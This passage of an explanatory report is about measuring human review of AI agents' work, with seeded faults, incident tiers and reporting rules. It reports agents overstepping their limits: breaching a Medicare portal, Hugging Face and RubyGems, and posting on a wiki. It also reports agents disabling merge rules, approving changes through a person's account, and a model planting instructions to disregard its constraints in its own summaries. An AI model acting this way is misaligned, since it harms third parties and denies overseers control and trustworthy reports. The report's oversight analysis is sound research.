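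In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed four years of records from one European airport. The airport aimed to project threat images into 2.9% of bags, and the data covered 1,199,838 projected images and 728 screeners. They compared these results with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items through the checkpoint.

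Screeners who found more projected threats also did better in the covert tests. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of finding the real item. This supports the main idea behind seeded faults, that people who are good at finding planted problems are also better at finding real ones.

But screeners found 79% of the real items in the covert tests and a larger share of the projected threats, perhaps partly because some projected threats look artificial. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), screeners rated a sample of the projected images and saw visual flaws in 24% of them. If seeded software faults are also easier to find than real ones, the payroll company's true detection rate is below 0.40. A fall in the measured rate would still be a useful warning, as long as the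 seeded faults stayed equally hard to find.

Keeping the test images equally difficult requires updating them. Screeners found a larger share of the projected threats over the four years, but Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had improved or become familiar with the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of its images every year. The researchers recommend replacing more, starting with the easiest, when the average score approaches 90%, because a test that nearly everyone passes cannot distinguish good screeners from average ones.

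The study also suggests how many tests each person needs. While the images were still challenging, about 100 projected threats per screener were enough for a rough comparison. More precise comparisons took between 357 and 728. The number for software reviewers may differ, but the payroll company plants only two faults a month for each reviewer and would need more than four years to reach 100. So it can use the results to judge its review process as a whole, but not to rank or punish individuals.

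AI developers have begun to test their automated monitors with planted problems. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, has run some of these tests on monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI. Pistillo and colleagues, who work there, report that nobody has yet run, or at least published, a comparable test of the people who review what the monitors flag. They also report that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and that staff review only about 50 of them.

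### How the indicators could look good while review fails

Assignment records can be perfect even if no qualified person has read the change. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) examined this problem at Bashi AI, a financial software start-up where Manji is technical lead. From 3 October 2026, all 263 merges into the main codebase, apart from routine updates by bots, had an approval from an account other than the author's. But 71 (27%) depended solely on an approval that an AI agent had submitted through Manji's account. Sometimes the agent was passing on Manji's decision and sometimes it had made the decision itself, but nobody had recorded which. Manji recommends recording who made a decision separately from whose account submitted it.

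A high share of "reviewed" changes can mislead for a similar reason. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that 71% of the agent-written pull requests in its sample had some review, but in 58% of those, only AI agents took part. People therefore left visible reviews on about 30% of all the agent-written pull requests, though they may have read others without commenting.

The lagging indicator for assignment improves if the company makes its qualifying test easier, because unqualified reviewers will then account for fewer of the missed faults.

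Reviewers will find a larger share of the seeded faults if they learn to recognise which faults are seeded or warn each other about them. The second team will report fewer faults if it rushes, or if it relies on the same AI tool as the original reviewers and overlooks the same things.

Review time is easier to collect than either of these measures, but an engineer can spend an hour on a change without understanding it, and the recorded time may not be time spent reading. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' code in open-source projects, and compared the earlier half of each person's reviews with the later half. The median time between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. The share of reviews that ended in approval also rose, from 30.1% to 36.8%, and reviewers wrote fewer comments,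 so a manager who took the longer times as a sign of greater care could be mistaken.

Yu and colleagues think that most of the extra time was waiting time and that the reviewers had probably got into the habit of approving. Over the same period, reviewers became less likely to approve code written by people in the same projects, so they had not become more lenient in general. But the study did not measure the code's quality. The agents may have improved, which would have made more approvals and fewer comments reasonable.

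Reviewers who do spend longer reading may be taking more care, or they may be struggling to understand the code. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) quotes developers who find AI-written code slow to review because they have to work out its purpose for themselves. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), however, found that agents' security-related changes took longer to review, attracted more discussion and were less likely to be merged, which looks like greater care. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) calls for field studies of fatigue and over-reliance on AI among reviewers, which would help to separate these explanations.

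The testing indicators depend on the quality of the tests. An agent that misunderstands how overtime pay works may write both the wrong calculation and a test that expects the wrong answer, and the change will pass. The lagging indicator counts only the faults that a required test should have caught, so a company with hardly any required tests will have an excellent score.

Test records can also be wrong. At Bashi AI, a script recorded failed checks as passing, and agents switched off the merge rules for individual changes. Manji found the gaps by checking the platform's original records to see whether each merged version had passed its test before the merge. The payroll company should calculate its testing indicator the same way, without relying on the agents' reports.

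Staff who monitor the AI may do well on practice faults because the company always runs them on weekday mornings. A quick first response can also be misleading. In an OpenAI incident that Pistillo and colleagues describe, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run went on for another two and a half hours. The table therefore measures the time until staff have undone the fault. The lagging indicator looks good if customers don't notice faults, and few people check their payslips closely enough to spot a small error.

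### AI systems change within months

The payroll company's detection rate measures how well its reviewers find the kinds of faults the current AI model makes. A new model may make fewer but subtler faults. If the company keeps planting the old kind, reviewers could score well on faults the agents no longer make. Pistillo and colleagues cite estimates that AI capabilities double roughly every four months, so a baseline can go out of date within a year.

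Frequent changes also limit how precise the estimate can be. To narrow the margin from 14 percentage points to five, the company would need about 370 seeded faults. At 50 a month, that would take more than seven months, and the company might have replaced the model by then. For the same reason, a five-year average like the API's for refineries would not be meaningful here.

However, refineries also have baselines that expire, such as the outdated calibration of the level transmitter at Texas City. In both cases, the solution is to measure again whenever something important changes, but AI makes this necessary much more often. Ghanem recommends measuring again whenever the model, supplier or additional training changes. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) derives a stricter rule from hazard analysis. Oversight must always match the AI's capabilities, and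 if it falls behind, the organisation must either improve the oversight or restrict what the AI can do.

The payroll company could apply both ideas by giving each baseline an expiry date. When a new model arrives, the company could restrict it to low-risk changes until reviewers had faced 100 new seeded faults, enough to measure their detection rate with a margin of error of about ten percentage points. It could also include some old faults among the new ones. If reviewers still found the old faults but missed the new ones, the faults had probably become harder, but if they missed more of both, the reviewers had probably got worse.

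### One mistake can appear everywhere

Two pipes in a refinery usually corrode at different rates. But if the same AI model writes all the payroll company's code, it can make the same mistake in every part of the software on the same day. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) lists this as one way AI systems differ from human employees, along with speed and scale.

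Using several different models helps less than one might expect. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026), AI agents wrote many versions of the same missile-defence program, using different models and programming languages. The researchers ran the 48 versions that passed an initial check on a million random test cases. At least two versions failed together in 429 cases, compared with the 115 expected if the versions had failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

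Ron and colleagues repeated a 1986 experiment with 27 human programmers, whose programs also failed together more often than chance would explain. Combining programs can still help when their failures are only partly independent. When the researchers grouped the AI-written versions in threes and took the majority answer, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131 per million cases. With fully independent failures, the average would have been below one, so the shared mistakes removed much of the protection that voting could have given.

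Combining reviewers can help in the same way. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on 265 changes that had introduced security flaws. Claude Opus 5.5 found 74.0% of the flaws and Grok 4.6 found 78.1%, while the combined findings of all the agents covered 91.3%, leaving 23 flaws that none of them found.

A repeated mistake can be easier to discover than a single one. Suppose the same mistake appears in ten changes, each sent to a different reviewer. If each reviewer has an independent 40% chance of noticing it, the chance that all ten miss it is about 0.6%. But if the mistake looks correct to everyone, all ten copies will pass. Once someone finds a repeated mistake, the company can search the rest of the code for copies, which is much easier than inspecting every pipe in a refinery.

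The indicators have to account for repeated faults. If 41 of the 80 recorded faults are copies of one mistake, the reviewers have found only 40 different mistakes, and the company should report both totals. The seeded faults also need to be varied, because fifty copies of one fault would mostly show how well reviewers find that fault.

### Models that can detect a test

Unlike a relief valve, an AI model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

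This is less of a problem for measuring human review than for evaluating the model itself. The payroll company can plant a fault after the agent has finished its work, so the agent's behaviour doesn't affect whether the reviewer finds it. The reviewers may still behave differently if they suspect a test. Pistillo and colleagues warn that, for this reason, the detection rate for seeded faults is probably higher than the rate for real ones.

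The second team's random sample avoids most of this difficulty. The company picks the 200 changes only after the agents have written them and the reviewers have approved them, so neither group could have known which changes the second team would reread.

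## Counting AI oversight failures and reporting them to people who can act

The payroll company's managers could use its indicators to check whether reviewers still catch faults, but regulators and customers need a measure that means the same thing at every company. In refining, that measure is loss of containment, which companies count under API RP 754 once enough material has escaped, whether or not it ignites. AI has no agreed equivalent. When OpenAI published rules for disclosing its own incidents in September 2026, it acknowledged that the industry had no explicit common standards, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

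### An AI equivalent of a leak

Escaped errors, the faults that get past human review, are one candidate for counting because they happen often enough. But someone has to recognise a fault before it can be counted, and people can disagree about whether a piece of code or an insurance decision is faulty.

A more promising candidate is the uncontained action, in which an AI agent exceeds the limits its organisation has set and the action takes effect before a person or an automated check stops it. These limits might cover which systems the agent may open and which actions need a person's approval. If an agent deletes a customer's files without the required approval, the deletion counts even if staff restore the files from a backup ten minutes later, just as an oil leak counts when a dike catches all of it. If the computer had refused the deletion, it would not count as an uncontained action,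 but the attempt would be worth recording.

Agents' actions usually leave traces in computer logs, so a company can search the logs for actions that nobody noticed at the time, much as the CSB found the unreported liquid levels at Texas City. But counting uncontained actions misses errors that exceed no limit, such as an agent miscalculating thousands of people's overtime, so the company still needs seeded faults and a second team to estimate its escaped errors.

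### An illustrative four-tier scale

The scale below is only an illustration, modelled on RP 754. No company or regulator uses it, and the dollar thresholds are simply API's.

| Tier | What it covers | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Uncontained actions that injure someone, open or change another organisation's non-public systems or data, or cost at least $100,000 to put right | An agent reads a supplier's private price list |
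| 2 | Other uncontained actions that affect people or systems outside the organisation, or cost at least $2,500 to put right | An agent posts on a public forum without approval |
| 3 | Smaller uncontained actions, attempts that a control stopped, and failed tests of a control | A permission system refuses an agent's request to delete files |
| 4 | The condition of the oversight itself | Staff read 92% of urgent alerts within an hour |

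An action counts once it exceeds a limit and takes effect, and its consequences determine only its tier. A seeded fault that reviewers miss is a failed test, so it belongs in Tier 3.

Each record should also include how long the organisation took to discover the action and how long it then took to tell the people affected. Recording these delays is less necessary under RP 754, because people usually notice a large release within hours, whereas evidence of an agent's intrusion can go unnoticed in a log for months.

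### Four incidents from 2026

IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that in June 2026 OpenAI asked an experimental model, which it did not intend to release, to research government spending on skin medicines in the Australian state of Victoria. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), the model opened non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government agency Services Australia runs the portal.

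Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the Australian government released in November, to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of "billions" of training and evaluation runs. The company told Services Australia about the breach on 10 September. It had found no evidence that the agent opened patients' records.

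This would be a Tier 1 event, because the agent opened another organisation's non-public files. OpenAI took about eight weeks to discover the breach and another four to tell the agency. The portal stayed online until 15 September, 88 days after the breach, and anyone else who found the same weakness before then could have used it.

Earlier the same morning, the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The material it downloaded appears to have been public, so this would be a Tier 3 event.

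In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's August technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. The company traced it to its own agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

Agents had also written roughly 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki that spring, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The wiki belonged to someone else, but it was public.

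| Incident | Tier | Time to discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare statistics portal | 1 | About eight weeks |
| Hugging Face | 1 | About a week |
| German wiki | 2 | Unclear |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | 3 | About eight weeks |

Hugging Face noticed that somebody had broken in, while Services Australia did not, which probably explains much of the difference in how long discovery took. OpenAI searched its older runs only because of the Hugging Face attack, and might otherwise have found the Medicare breach much later or not at all.

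### Where people could dispute the tier

OpenAI's agents also retrieved configuration data and summary statistics from a reporting system at Victoria's health department. IT-Online reports that it is unclear how much of this the agents should have been able to see, because that depends on the department's policies. Depending on those policies, the retrieval was either a Tier 1 event or not an event. A sensible rule would be to count it until the data's owner says the access was allowed. CCPS is similarly cautious about leaks of unknown duration.

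What a company knows about an event can also change. OpenAI said in an email of 10 September that it had no evidence that the model had accessed credentials at Services Australia, but in a later statement it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. A company should therefore be able to move an event to a different tier, and should publish the correction.

People who agree on the facts may still disagree about how serious they are. Services Australia rated the Medicare breach "low" in impact. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the situation "obviously unacceptable" and expressed extreme concern to OpenAI, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The agency may have been thinking of the data, which included no patient records, while Albanese may have been thinking of a company's software breaking into a government system.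 A written rule that puts every intrusion into non-public systems in Tier 1 would settle the tier, but people could still disagree about how worried to be.

It is also hard to decide where one event ends and the next begins. In September OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model had inserted instructions to disregard its normal constraints into 27 summaries of its own work. That could count as one event or 27, and the German wiki could count as one or 18,000. A company could count all actions with the same cause and target as one event, and record the number of actions beside it.

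Some events are hard to classify because nobody kept the right records. At Bashi AI, for example, the approvals that an agent decided on its own might count as uncontained actions, but nobody recorded which approvals those were.

### Tasks, agent-hours or actions

A large developer's agents do far more work than a small one's, so a fair comparison needs a rate. API divides events by hours worked. For AI agents, the obvious denominators are tasks, hours of running time and individual actions.

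The choice of denominator can decide whether a new model looks safer. Suppose a company's agents carry out 2 million tasks a month. The old model takes 30 minutes and 50 actions per task, and has six uncontained actions a month. The new model takes 15 minutes and 100 actions per task, and has nine.

| Uncontained actions per million | Old model | New model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 3 | 4.5 | +50% |
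| Agent-hours | 6 | 18 | +200% |
| Actions | 0.06 | 0.045 | −25% |

Tasks are probably a better denominator than agent-hours or actions. Agent-hours fall when computers get faster, and an agent can double its actions without doing more useful work. But tasks are getting longer as AI improves, so a company should report short and long tasks separately, with the number of events beside each rate.

OpenAI's published incidents can't yet be used to calculate a rate of AI misbehaviour. The company warned that its reports describe individual instances and are not evidence of how often such behaviour occurs, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*.

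A reported rate also depends on how thoroughly the company has searched. Anthropic told an Australian parliamentary hearing in October that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no evidence of similar breaches of Australian government websites, according to The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks*. If there were 300 million transcripts and the review would have recognised every breach, the true rate could still be as high as one in 100 million, by the same reasoning as for years without an explosion. If the review would have recognised only half of them, the true rate could be as high as one in 50 million. To find out which assumption is closer, someone would have to plant known breaches among the transcripts and count how many the review recognised.

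### Reports that combine incidents

As BP's safety figures moved up the company, staff combined them until executives could no longer see the figures for individual refineries. AI developers have also tended to publish incidents in batches. OpenAI said it had often waited until it could report several together or add them to a system card, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. Developers usually publish a system card, which describes a model's abilities, tests and risks, when they release the model. A model that is never released may not get one, and the model that opened the Medicare files was not meant for release.

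OpenAI now plans to report incidents individually. On 16 September it published six reports with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. ("Misalignment" means that a model's behaviour departs from what its developers or users intended.) Individual reports preserve the detail that BP's summaries lost. However, the company gives priority to new kinds of behaviour and to findings that challenge its assumptions, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026). That is reasonable for research, but repeats of known failures, which are needed to detect a trend, may go unpublished.

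Information can also be delayed after it leaves the developer. OpenAI sent its Medicare warning, which described a "security vulnerability", to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Services Australia's staff saw the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after it arrived. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the October hearing that the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). By then, OpenAI had reported another breach to the New South Wales government within 48 hours.

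### Deadlines and triggers for action

BP's executives could watch a backlog grow, but no backlog size required them to act. OpenAI's framework sets deadlines for publishing cases, not for fixing the problems. It aims to publish simple cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within 12, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Complex cases have no fixed deadline. The Hugging Face attack would have been a complex case, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026), so the deadlines do not cover some of the most serious incidents.

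They would still be an improvement. OpenAI published six incidents in September but had discovered at least two of them on 25 May, almost four months earlier, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*.

OpenAI has also acted on its findings. In September it paused training and evaluation that involved tool use for its most capable models. It said it would resume training them when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place, a condition that outsiders can't check.

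Siméon Campos and colleagues propose a more definite rule in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. A developer first sets a risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept. It then chooses key risk indicators, which measure how dangerous its AI is, and key control indicators, which measure how well its safeguards work. Each risk indicator threshold is paired with a control indicator threshold. Once the AI reaches the first, the safeguards must meet the second, and if they can't, the developer pauses development.

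In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, the risk threshold is a score of 60% on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. A model that reaches it needs a specified level of security to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. They acknowledge that linking test scores to damage is still difficult.

In their method, any two of the three quantities (the tolerance, the risk threshold and the control threshold) determine the third. Suppose a company will accept 20 uncontained actions a year, and its agents attempt 400 actions beyond their limits. Its controls then have to stop this share:

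1 − 20 ÷ 400 = 95%

If a new model attempts 1,000 such actions, the controls have to stop 98%. If they still stop only 95%, 50 will take effect, and the company has to restrict the model until the controls improve. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) recommends adding a safety margin, because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. A company following this advice might require 99%.

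### Incentives to find nothing

BP paid its managers partly for a low injury rate. AI developers also have a reason to report few incidents, or not to look for them, because publishing one invites criticism and official inquiries. CNA reports that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders had made them public, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of software packages. OpenAI officials also knew about the German wiki and chose not to disclose it. The company later said that the wiki case was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. That may have been the whole reason, but OpenAI was also dealing with the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack and had little to gain from another embarrassing story.

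The organisations affected by a failure may also prefer not to publicise it. After Services Australia learned of the Medicare breach, its head of cybersecurity planned to ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything without mutual consent.

Companies can also have commercial reasons to be open. Financial Express links OpenAI's new framework to its preparations to sell shares to the public, since investors may trust a company more if it reports its own failures.

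### Legal duties to report

OpenAI has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The Next Web reports that the code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The reports go to the EU's AI Office and national authorities, not to the public. The German wiki case fits neither category well, so the code leaves out cases where an agent exceeds its limits without causing a security breach or measurable harm. A count of uncontained actions would include them.

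The deadlines run from when the developer becomes aware of the incident. If a five-day limit had applied to the Medicare breach, it would have expired on 17 August, more than three weeks before OpenAI told the agency. But it would not have shortened the eight weeks before OpenAI became aware of the breach. A developer that searches its logs less often becomes aware later and gets a later deadline. Regulators could correct this by also setting a maximum interval between searches.

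California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. Illinois is set to require outside audits from 2028.

Anthropic supported SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, now considers such laws insufficient, according to The Decoder. He wants qualified outsiders to test models before release and a government agency to have the power to block dangerous ones. OpenAI told the Australian hearing that it would support mandatory reporting of breaches, and Australia plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

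### Outside checks

BP's refineries could mark a repair as closed when it hadn't been made, because nobody independent checked. OpenAI's employees may flag any incident, but the company's own staff decide whether to publish it. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, welcomed OpenAI's framework but noted that it "remains internal and voluntary", according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*.

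Anthropic went further in September 2026, when it committed to let independent evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement whose signatories promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the non-profit METR had begun working inside the company. METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company assesses the dangers of its own models.

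Six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto the findings, and METR may publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs approval to publish.

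This resembles the independent monitor that the Baker Panel recommended for BP, and METR's right to object in public makes it harder for Anthropic to hide bad news. The main weakness is that Anthropic chooses its evaluators, so it could replace a demanding one. An evaluator that wants to keep its access may also soften its criticism.

A company can meet every reporting deadline in OpenAI's framework, the EU code and the two state laws without measuring how many faults its human reviewers find. The control indicators that Campos and colleagues give as examples don't measure this either. They include how easily users can get round a model's safeguards and how much of a neural network researchers can reverse engineer. Under their method, though, a company could, for example, require reviewers to find 60% of seeded faults before it let agents change payment code.

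The omission matters because developers rely on people at critical moments. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have detected the Medicare breach and called staff to review it urgently. OpenAI could test this by planting similar activity in its training runs, then measuring how often staff recognise it and how long they take to stop it. METR could run the same test at Anthropic.

### The case against publishing the figures

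A company that has to publish a count of uncontained actions can lower the count by loosening its agents' limits. Suppose it had 12 uncontained actions last year and then rewrites its rules so that eight of them would have been allowed. Next year's count may fall to four even though the agents behave as before. The raised alarm threshold at Bhopal had much the same effect. Publishing the limits along with the count would expose the change.

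Confidentiality is a stronger objection. Anthropic argues that some safety information could help malicious actors, and that some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Those details can be essential for judging a model's risks, and NDTV reports that this has caused disputes between developers and evaluators. Disclosing an incident too early can also do harm. If OpenAI had publicly described the Medicare breach in August, while the portal was still online, it might have shown others where to attack.

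These are good reasons to delay or redact descriptions, but they hardly apply to totals. Publishing the number of Tier 1 events in a year would reveal very little about how a company trains its models. A developer could tell the affected organisation immediately, give evaluators and regulators the details, and publish the description once the weakness is gone.

False comparisons are harder to avoid. Suppose two companies each run 100 million tasks a year. One searches the logs of every task and finds 12 uncontained actions. The other searches 5% of its logs and finds one. A newspaper could report that the first company's agents are 12 times as dangerous, although the second company found more per task searched, at a rate of 20 per 100 million compared with 12. Because the second company found only one event, its true rate could be anywhere from less than one to more than 100 per 100 million,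 so the figures don't show which company is safer.
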